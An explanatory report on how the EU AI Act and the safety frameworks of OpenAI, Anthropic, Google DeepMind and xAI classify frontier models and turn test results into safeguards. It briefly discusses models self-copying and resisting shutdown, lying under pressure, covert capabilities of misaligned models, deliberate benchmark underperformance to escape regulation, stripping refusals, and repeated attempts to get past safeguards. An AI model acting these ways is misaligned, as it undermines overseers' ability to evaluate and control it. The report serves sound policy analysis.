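Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

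If a company modifying a model does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, it compares the compute used for the modification with a third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it does not. If the modification of a model with systemic risk exceeds the compute limit, the Commission presumes that the new version also has high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission.

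The Commission set the threshold relative to the original model's training compute because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. It accepts that few modifications currently reach a third of the original compute. But a modification can change a model substantially with far less. If another company had turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1, for example, it would have used well under a third of V3's training compute. Removing a model's trained refusals of dangerous requests probably takes even less compute, and could greatly increase its systemic risk. The broader standard of "significant change" might cover these cases, but a company that relies on the indicative test would conclude that it doesn't.

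### A status that depends on other models

Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission confirms in its guidelines that this level is not fixed. A model can therefore stop meeting the definition without changing, when other developers release more capable ones.

The definition also doesn't specify how close a model must be to the best one to count as matching it. The guidelines refer to models "amongst" the most advanced, which suggests a group, but they set no margin. Researchers have proposed using a benchmark score to set one.

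A model that falls behind the frontier might keep its systemic-risk status for years. A provider can argue against the classification when it notifies the Commission, but Article 52 provides for later reassessment only if the Commission designated the model. The presumption still covers Llama 3.1 405B, for example, although that model is now far behind the frontier.

Raising the threshold would remove such models from the systemic-risk category. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and can also add benchmarks. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline lists a 2026 amendment to the Act, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 kept Article 51's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

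Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would free Llama from the presumption of systemic risk, but also GPT-5. If the threshold stays where it is and the number of models above it grows as forecast, most of them will not be among the most advanced. Rebuttals would then be justified for most of the models the presumption covers, although the Act treats successful rebuttals as exceptional.

### Is systemic risk the same as being at the frontier?

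Hacker and colleagues think the relative definition is a conceptual mistake. In finance, where the term comes from, a systemic risk is one that can spread through and destabilise a whole system. They argue that an ordinary AI model can present such a risk, just as an ordinary bank can. They point to image models well behind the frontier that people have used to make fake nude pictures of real women and girls.

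Whether a risk counts as systemic depends partly on what it means for the risk to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, which can be read in three ways. On the first reading, the whole category of risk must be unique to the most advanced models. This would exclude almost everything, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation to some degree. On the second, the level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models. On the third, the risk need only arise from capabilities, such as producing text, that the most advanced models have, even if many other models share them.

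Hacker and colleagues would prefer something like the third reading but conclude that the second fits the law best. The second reading has the strange result that if old and new models are equally dangerous in some respect, the danger is not systemic, however great it is. They also point out that if progress stalled and many models reached a similar level, nobody could say which were the "most advanced".

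The strongest defence of the classification is that it directs scrutiny to the models that need it most, the newest ones. The European Commission says in its Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* that the most advanced models may pose novel risks because they push the state of the art, and that the set of classified models may change as society adapts to more advanced ones. The Commission also notes that less advanced models can pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding, and it can designate those too.

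This reply works for unfamiliar risks and for risks to which society actually adapts. As with relative compute thresholds, it is much weaker for biological weapons. Suppose an older model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The Commission could try to designate it, but would have to find that its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of current frontier models. That finding would be hard to make if the model had few users and had fallen far behind on general benchmarks.

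Part of the disagreement is about wording. Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may limit the duties to certain models, for instance to spare small companies or concentrate enforcement, but they want the Act to state those limits separately from its definition of systemic risk. Under the current wording, a provider whose model drops out of the classification can say that it no longer legally counts as posing a systemic risk, even though nobody has learned anything new about what the model can do. The EU's Digital Services Act avoids this problem because a platform's status depends on its own number of users, not on how advanced newer platforms are.

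### ESM3, a model that fails the first step

The first step can exclude a model before anyone assesses how dangerous it is. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of protein models. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it predicts the rest, which lets biologists design new proteins. The three models have 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download an open version of the smallest, but the other two are available only through an online service with safety filters.

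Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. These judgements are subjective and nobody has tested them in a laboratory. They also acknowledge that researchers disagree about how much such tools add to real-world risk. But the risk does not have to be certain to justify at least assessing it, and assessment is one of the duties that classification would impose.

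ESM3 produces proteins, not human language, so it fails the guidelines' indicative test. The guidelines also give models of "physical systems" as an example outside the definition. As a result, the Commission never considers Annex XIII, which explicitly mentions biological sequences. Qureshi and colleagues take that mention as a sign that lawmakers had biological risks in mind. This is plausible, though the phrase could equally refer to general-purpose models that can also read such sequences.

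There are grounds for treating ESM3 as general-purpose despite the exclusion. A recital to the Act suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training should count as general, and all three sizes of ESM3 have that many parameters. In questions and answers published before the guidelines, the Commission also accepted that a model can be general-purpose even if its developer built it to be good at tasks in one field. Since the guidelines allow exceptions, the Commission could probably treat ESM3 as general-purpose without any change in the law, and then designate it. Qureshi and colleagues consider this the easiest short-term remedy, although they would also like the Commission to revise the guidelines.

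However, the paper appears to contain an error in its compute figures that affects which remedies would work. It reports that the smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens using 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times the guidelines' threshold. With those parameter and token counts, the usual formula gives 6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (7.71 × 10¹¹), or about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/165 of the paper's figure. The table applies the formula to all three sizes, assuming that each saw the 771 billion tokens once.

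| ESM3 version | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 6.5 × 10²¹ | No |
| 7 billion parameters | 3.2 × 10²² | No |
| 98 billion parameters | 4.5 × 10²³ | Yes |

The figure of 1.07 × 10²⁴ is almost certainly for the largest version. No other version comes close to it, and the largest would reach it with a little more than two passes through the data.

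If so, the open version fails both halves of the indicative test. Removing the language requirement, one of the paper's proposals, would bring in only the largest version, which already has safety filters. The open version, which anyone can download and which worries Qureshi and colleagues most, would still be excluded. The lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for biological models in the revoked US executive order would have missed it too.

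Two of the paper's other proposals would work better. The Commission could adopt a separate test for models that perform many distinct tasks within one field, or lawmakers could amend the Act to let the Commission designate a model whether or not it is general-purpose. The amendment would be more reliable but would take much longer.

### Risk tiers after classification

A provider must manage systemic risks once its model is classified as having them, but the classification does not determine how much protection the model needs. To work that out, the provider can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary July 2025 document on ways to comply with the Act. According to Hacker and colleagues, the Code specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic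 risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but Hacker and colleagues are unsure whether risks such as discrimination will get much attention in practice.

For each of the four specified risks, the signatory defines a series of measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so if a model reaches the top tier, the signatory has to add another above it. In cybersecurity, for example, a model might reach a lower tier if it can help a novice exploit known software flaws, and a higher tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws unaided. The signatory also explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

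These tiers are much closer to a fixed capability threshold than the classification is. A model that can exploit unknown flaws unaided stays in its tier when a competitor releases something better. The Act uses a relative standard to decide which models need close attention, and the Code uses a more absolute one to decide what to do about them, which seems sensible. But the duty behind the tiers applies only while a model is classified as having systemic risk. Providers also write their own tiers, so two companies could place the same capability at different levels.

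### Enforcement so far

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

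The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents.

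Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. A designated model should appear on it. Outsiders would find a successful rebuttal harder to detect, because the model would be missing from the list, like one that had never crossed the threshold.

The Commission relies heavily on what providers tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. Compute claims are probably easier to check, since cloud companies' records could confirm them. To check a claim that a model lacks high-impact capabilities, the Commission or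 an independent evaluator would have to test the model and try hard to elicit those capabilities.

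## A proposed benchmark formula for the EU threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities based on its training compute, but it also directs the Commission to supplement the law's benchmarks and indicators as technology changes.

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest combining several benchmark scores into one number and comparing it with the number for a chosen reference model. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, which had set up a pool of 15 outside experts to advise on the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The proposal expresses their opinion, not the Commission's.

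### How the formula works

The worked example uses four benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro: exam questions with ten possible answers each
- GPQA-diamond: science questions that can take a human expert more than 30 minutes
- MATH-level-5: the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems
- HumanEval: programming problems

In a real version of the formula, Hobbhahn and colleagues would add two tests of AI agents on software engineering and machine learning. To keep costs down, they would use only part of any benchmark that costs more than about $1,000 to run or takes a skilled person more than three days.

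The method first standardises the scores on each benchmark by subtracting the average across all models and dividing by a measure of how widely the scores vary. This puts easy and hard tests on the same scale.

It then applies principal component analysis, which treats each model as a point in a space with one axis for each benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the points form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it is its general capability score. In the example, this direction accounts for 69% of the variation in the standardised scores, and the next two account for 18% and 6%.

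Let P, G, M and H be a model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1. The formula is then:

score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

The cut-off is 0.99, GPT-4o's score. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o for illustration and would leave the real choice to the regulator. The published formula is rounded and gives 0.98 for GPT-4o's own results, so a legal version would need more decimal places.

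The regulator's choice of benchmarks and reference model would probably affect the outcome much more than the method of weighting. A point on GPQA-diamond counts for more than a point on HumanEval mainly because GPQA-diamond scores vary less. Once the scores are standardised, the four benchmarks have almost equal weights, between 0.233 and 0.264. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore also offer a simpler version close to a plain average. In their data, a plain average with GPT-4o as the reference selects the same nine models as the full formula.

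### Stages before the formula

To avoid running every test on weak models, the study also proposes a staged version:

1. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is not assumed to have high-impact capabilities.
2. Nor is a model that scores below 40% on GPQA-diamond or 45% on MATH-level-5.
3. The remaining models take the other tests, and the formula decides.

Falling short on just one of the two benchmarks probably excludes a model at the second stage, because the study's summary says that poor performance on "individual benchmarks" is enough. The study's wording of that stage could also mean that a model has to fall short on both.

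On that reading, the stages require an adequate score on each of the three benchmarks. The formula does not, because a high score on one benchmark can offset a low score on another. A model that loses one percentage point on MMLU-Pro can make up for it by gaining 0.8 of a point on GPQA-diamond. It could even score zero on any one of the formula's four benchmarks and still pass with perfect scores on the other three.

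The first two models in this table are invented, and the others come from the study.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Formula | First two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model A | 64% | 70% | 95% | 97% | 2.81 | Fails the first |
| Invented model B | 66% | 41% | 46% | 80% | 0.45 | Passes both |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 | Passes both |
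| Mistral Large 2411 | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 | Passes both |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 68.8% | 43.9% | 49.2% | 81.7% | 0.74 | Passes both |

For model A, the sum is 1.664 + 2.289 + 2.185 + 1.921 − 5.25, or about 2.81. That would rank it second among the study's 33 models, but the first stage excludes it for missing the MMLU-Pro mark by one point. Model B passes both stages but falls well short of the formula's cut-off, as do the real models Mistral Large 2411 and Nova Pro. This can happen because the stages only decide which models go on to the formula.

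Model A shows the main problem with the stages, which are meant to save money on models that would fail anyway but can also exclude a model that would easily have passed. This didn't happen in the study's data, where all nine models at or above the cut-off also passed both stages, but it could happen with a model trained mainly for mathematics and programming.

The stages also make cheating easier. OpenAI's o3-mini has the highest score in the study, 3.11, but its developer could take it out of the category by lowering its MMLU-Pro score from 79.2% to just under 65%. Under the formula alone, o3-mini would stay in the category even with an MMLU-Pro score of zero. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage deliberate underperformance, since customers also look at these benchmarks. They would also ban training on the test questions and use the regulator's result if the regulator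 got a substantially better score with the same methods.

### The data and the robustness tests

The researchers ran the four benchmarks on 33 models and filled in a few missing values with estimates based on the rest of the table. They call the exercise a proof of concept with many known failures, and some of the numbers are clearly wrong. DeepSeek-R1 ranks third from bottom, at −2.66, because it kept running out of tokens before answering. DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from, scores 1.83. Llama 2 7B, a small, old model, supposedly got 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly more than OpenAI's o1-preview, but only 8.3% on MMLU-Pro, which is worse than guessing.

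Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the method by changing the data and checking how much the ranking changed. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 points | 0.97 |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 points | 0.91 |
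| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed (average) | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed (average) | 0.81 |

They conclude that the method is "sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes". That seems right for ranking models across a wide range, from Llama 2 to o3-mini. A value of 0.91 means only about 23 of the 528 pairs of models change order.

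Errors in the scores matter most, however, for models close to the legal threshold. If the four scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the formula's result has a standard deviation of about 0.13. Mistral Large 2411 is only 0.05 below the cut-off, so it would score above the cut-off roughly a third of the time. The regulator could average more runs, or ask for other evidence when a model is within a set distance of the cut-off.

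The tests also assume that errors are random. A systematic error can do serious damage, as with DeepSeek-R1, whose result would have excluded it at the first stage. The study's reason for not requiring testers to bring out each model's best performance is that the method only compares models. This works if weak elicitation lowers all scores by about the same amount, but Starace's experiments with scaffolds showed that the effect can differ greatly between models.

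Principal component analysis has a related weakness. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* explains that the method has no separate term for errors specific to one benchmark, so those errors end up in the capability estimate. A latent factor model, a similar technique, estimates them separately. For example, if many models had been trained on HumanEval's answers, a factor model could treat part of their high scores as specific to HumanEval.

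### Updates and saturation

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, cut-offs and testing instructions every six months. They used GPT-4o as the reference model to illustrate the position in February 2025, but say that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July. Replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview would reduce the number of models that meet the cut-off from nine to two, out of 33. The method therefore gives the Act's vague phrase "match or exceed" a precise meaning only after someone has decided which model is just advanced enough.

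The four benchmarks were already becoming outdated when the study came out. According to the study, HumanEval may have been saturated by May 2025, and MMLU-Pro might soon be. In its data, o3-mini scored 95.2% on MATH-level-5 and 97.0% on HumanEval, leaving later models little room to improve. GPQA-diamond left more room, with a top score of 71.7%. In May 2026, the website Tech Jacks Solutions reported that the best models' MMLU-Pro scores were clustered between the high 80s and 90%. That report is weak evidence, but it is consistent with a study, cited in *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), that found that nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated and that older ones were more likely to be.

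The study's rule might not remove MMLU-Pro. It counts a benchmark as saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum score, and models scoring about 90% fall well short of that. The regulator could lower the maximum to allow for faulty questions, but it would be better to check whether the benchmark still separates the leading models.

Because the benchmarks are saturated, the regulator has no good choice of reference model. If it kept GPT-4o, almost any serious model released in 2026 would probably pass, including many well behind the frontier. If it chose a leading 2026 model, small errors could decide the result. Two models that differ by one point on all four benchmarks are only 0.10 apart on the formula, less than the standard deviation of 0.13 that modest random errors produce.

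### What the score measures

The formula scores a model relative to other models. A score of zero is about average for the 33 models in the table, and the cut-off is another model's score. This fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which is also relative. The formula differs from the compute threshold in two cases where the threshold seems to misclassify a model. DeepSeek-V3 is below 10²⁵ FLOP but scores well above GPT-4o, while Llama 3.1 405B is above the compute threshold but scores only 0.52.

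The score is much weaker evidence of any particular danger. None of the four benchmarks tests whether a model can break into a network or guide an amateur through making a pathogen. A high score makes such abilities more likely, but it isn't sufficient for them. It isn't necessary either, since a specialised model could be dangerous with a low score. These benchmarks can't be run on the protein model ESM3, for example.

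Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that the method covers only high-impact capabilities, that the choice of benchmarks limits how general the score is, and that coding benchmarks would be useless for assessing biological capabilities. They also leave open whether the method is suitable for classifying models as having systemic risk.

A general score could still help decide which models need more expensive tests. Vanschoren's separate study on safety benchmarks (edited by Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez, 2025) recommends rigorous safety tests only for models that reach a capability threshold or are intended for high-risk fields. The second condition matters for specialised models, which might never reach a general threshold.

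### Later general indices

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids some of the formula's practical problems. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which, according to Zhu, combines 38 benchmarks into one scale covering 179 models. Because the scale does not depend on four particular tests, a regulator could add harder benchmarks as existing ones became saturated and still compare new models with older models. The regulator could then choose a cut-off that rises with the frontier or one that stays fixed.

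A fixed cut-off would still not correspond to a known danger. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the score as an abstract number with no human baseline. METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because it is expressed as a task length, but it covers a narrower range of work.

Any single number also hides differences between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* mentions an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second component, which its author called "Claudiness". Models that score high on it, often Anthropic's Claude models, are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. For a law concerned with cyberattacks, that pattern could matter more than a few points of general capability.

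Zhu used a leaderboard from July 2026 to test how much a single index leaves out. Across the 96 model configurations with results for all twelve benchmarks, one general factor dominated, and a model's release date explained about half of the variation in that factor. A general index is therefore a reasonable guide to which models are the most advanced, but release dates alone might provide much of the same information.

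Zhu then used the other results to predict scores on four benchmarks of paid professional or agentic work. A simple average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement deserves little weight because it disappeared with another family of prediction methods. Even at 81%, about a fifth of the variation on these ordinary work tasks is unexplained, and there is little reason to assume that a general index would predict rare and dangerous skills any better.

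### Whether the Commission has adopted a benchmark

The Commission does not appear to have adopted this formula or any other benchmark cut-off. Its *General FAQ* says it drew on the Joint Research Centre's experts for its 2025 guidelines, but the guidelines leave new benchmarks to later legislation. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal document had lowered the priority of the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one.

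Legal uncertainty is another reason for caution, besides slow administration. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, supports a capability-based option but warns that benchmarks saturate, turn over quickly and lack standard methods, so they provide too little legal certainty to be relied on fully. Companies plan training runs well in advance, and a cut-off that changed every six months could move before a run finished.

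For now, benchmark scores mainly help providers get their models out of the classification. A high score alone does not bring in a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, such as DeepSeek-V3. In its FAQ, the European Commission says it does not expect providers of such models to meet the safety and security duties unless it has designated the model.

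## How AI companies' safety frameworks turn test results into decisions

AI companies have gone further than the Commission in using test results. Under several companies' frameworks, a score can lead to tighter security, a delayed release or a halt to development. But the score rarely determines the response by itself, because company officials first judge what it means.

### From threat model to safeguards

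Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow roughly the same procedure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets it out in detail:

1. The company describes how a model could lead to severe harm (a threat model).
2. It states in words the level of capability that would meaningfully increase the risk. This is the capability threshold.
3. It chooses tests and sets a score on each that suggests a model may have reached the threshold. OpenAI calls these scores "indicative thresholds".
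4. Officials review the results and judge whether the model has reached the capability threshold. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.
5. If the model has reached the threshold, the company must have adequate safeguards before going ahead.

The scores in step 3 are only markers for the capability that step 2 sets as the threshold. For example, a model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds when it helps researchers as much as if each had a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. No test score is equivalent to that, so someone has to decide how strongly the scores suggest that a model has reached the threshold.

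OpenAI says it wants tests with "high precision and high recall". Recall, also called sensitivity, is the chance that a model with the capability passes the test, and precision is the chance that a model that passes has the capability. A test with perfect recall would be a necessary marker, and one with perfect precision would be a sufficient marker. OpenAI's framework treats results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and doesn't assume that real tests achieve perfect recall or precision. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts, before it decides.

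OpenAI sets thresholds only for capabilities that meet five criteria, one of which is that it can measure them. It puts some other capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, on a separate research list with no High or Critical level. A capability can therefore lack a threshold partly because nobody has a good enough test for it.

### The "cannot rule out" standard

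Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026, allowed the company to keep its existing safeguards only if it could show that a model was "sufficiently far below" each capability threshold. Otherwise, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

To show this, Anthropic had to do four things:

- identify the most likely and serious threats
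- produce strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills
- try to elicit those skills with the resources of a realistic attacker, who might have stolen the weights
- forecast whether more training or better elicitation would change the results before the next full round of tests

This is an argument from inability with a fixed consequence if it fails. The duty can apply even when a model probably lacks the capability. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that it might be unable for a long time to rule out a capability in models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold. It relied on this standard when it strengthened its biology safeguards in 2025.

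A safe margin below a capability threshold is hard to specify. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, specified a sixfold margin in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, and that it could not predict such margins with confidence using its techniques. It had relied on rough predictions instead. Later versions of the policy left the size of the margin to judgement.

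The 2025 policy required Anthropic to repeat the full tests after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computation, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. This is a better retesting trigger than raw compute, which barely increased from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 even though the model improved.

OpenAI's framework lists no equivalent default among the Safety Advisory Group's options. If a model's scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group "may conclude" that the model lacks the capability. If the scores reach the thresholds, the group can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for more research. In practice, OpenAI has also applied safeguards when it was uncertain about a model's capability, as it did with High cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

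Under OpenAI's framework, the safeguards a model needs depend on the capability level it is found to have reached. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of risk, and needs adequate safeguards during development too. OpenAI says it will halt further development at that level until it has specified suitable safeguards.

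### Early warnings and fixed figures

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines capability thresholds called critical capability levels. The company runs "early warning evaluations" for each level, with an "alert threshold" set below that level because a model could reach it between rounds of tests. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response.

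A good alert threshold is a necessary marker with a safety margin. Every model at the critical level should already have triggered it, and many models that trigger it will not yet have reached that level. False positives are less of a problem in this design because an alert first leads to more analysis, but a false negative is as serious as under any other framework.

xAI's August 2025 framework instead put figures into the policy itself. To be acceptable for deployment, a system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will lie under pressure. Outsiders can check a fixed figure more easily than an official's judgement, and a company can't quietly reinterpret it after seeing the results.

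However, these figures measure how a model behaves with its safeguards in place. A model able to explain how to make a pathogen can meet the first limit by refusing to answer, so meeting it is not evidence that the model lacks the capability. Meeting the limit may not even show that the safeguards are adequate. If a model answered 4% of dangerous requests and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have an 87% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, but determined users can learn from their failures.

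### What changed in version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. The policy, now at version 3.4, lists two sets of measures beside each capability threshold. The first set is Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do. The second is what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

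The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it commits to itself is widest for automated AI research. It recommends that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require roughly Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights from state-level attackers. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research and keep detailed records of its AI development, but it does not promise that level of protection.

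Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report on its public models and some internal ones. Unlike a system card, which mostly describes one model, a Risk Report has to assess the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes eight main claims in its argument about misaligned models. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Most of the others concern the models' tendencies and whether safeguards would prevent harm, so the argument no longer has to depend entirely on models failing capability tests.

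The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve it too.

Version 3 also changed how the policy treats unclear evidence. Under the 2025 policy, failure to rule out a capability was sufficient to require stronger safeguards. Under version 3.4, a model or trend meets the automated research threshold only "if we determine" that it does. Anthropic might still act on unclear evidence, but the policy no longer requires it to. The burden of proof remains on the developer mainly in the recommendations for the industry.

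The table compares the frameworks. Each framework's marker is what the company looks at, and meeting it suggests more risk.

| Framework | Marker | If the model meets it | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 (replaced) | Too capable on tests to show that it is well below the threshold | Anthropic treats the model as past the threshold and strengthens safeguards | Existing safeguards stay, if elicitation and forecasts also support this |
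| Anthropic, version 3.4 (automated research) | A pace of progress, or an ability to replace research staff | Anthropic decides whether the threshold is met, then follows its own plans | Regular Risk Reports continue |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Indicative scores on automated tests | Officials find the threshold crossed, find it not crossed, or ask for more evidence | Officials may clear the model |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Alert thresholds on early warning tests | The company assesses how close the model is and prepares a response | The company tests again later |
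| xAI, 2025 | Rates of harmful answers and dishonesty above fixed limits | The system fails the criteria for deployment | The system meets those criteria |

### Did version 3 weaken the policy?

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also says that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, that the US government had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that no company could meet some of the higher standards alone. RAND describes its highest security level, SL5, as "currently not possible".

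Incentives are another reason. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that crossing a higher threshold under the old policy would have led to very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a motive not to declare that it had crossed one. A company's own finding that it has not crossed a threshold deserves less trust the more the company would lose by crossing it.

Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first reacted rather negatively. They were most concerned that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. They think this makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal of danger, and they doubt that Anthropic could send the same signal by admitting high risk in a Risk Report while defending a release.

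Williams and Freund also say that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the old commitment was binding. They worry that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent in return. Another concern is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest some fairly easy commitments it could have added, such as requiring the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability level.

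One reply is that the old commitment was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, but OpenAI must first confirm that the competitor's release has happened, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. Under either policy, crossing a threshold was never strictly sufficient to guarantee the full safeguards.

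Another consideration is that Anthropic kept its existing protections and weakened only its promises for the future. It also agreed to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. After weighing these points, Williams and Freund came to a more positive view, because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place promises it will not follow. They add that the outcome depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other companies respond.

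This seems right about the old promise, but honesty about a constraint doesn't replace the protection the promise was meant to provide. Anthropic has met at least one of its new public goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, nearly three months early. It compared the system with the results of its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such weaknesses. This is a real test, though Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

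### Two definitions of automated AI research

Automated AI research makes these problems especially clear. If AI systems did most of a company's research, its models might improve faster than the company could test or protect them. Much of the danger could arise inside the company before it released anything.

OpenAI has two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. At this level, OpenAI must strengthen its security. A model reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it cuts the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of what equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the first condition a leading indicator and the second a lagging one. Either is sufficient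 for Critical, at which point OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's 2025 policy also had two thresholds. A model reached the lower one if it could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely. The higher one was the ability to dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", roughly the growth in effective compute. Version 3 replaced them with a single threshold, which Anthropic can meet in either of two ways:

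- Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
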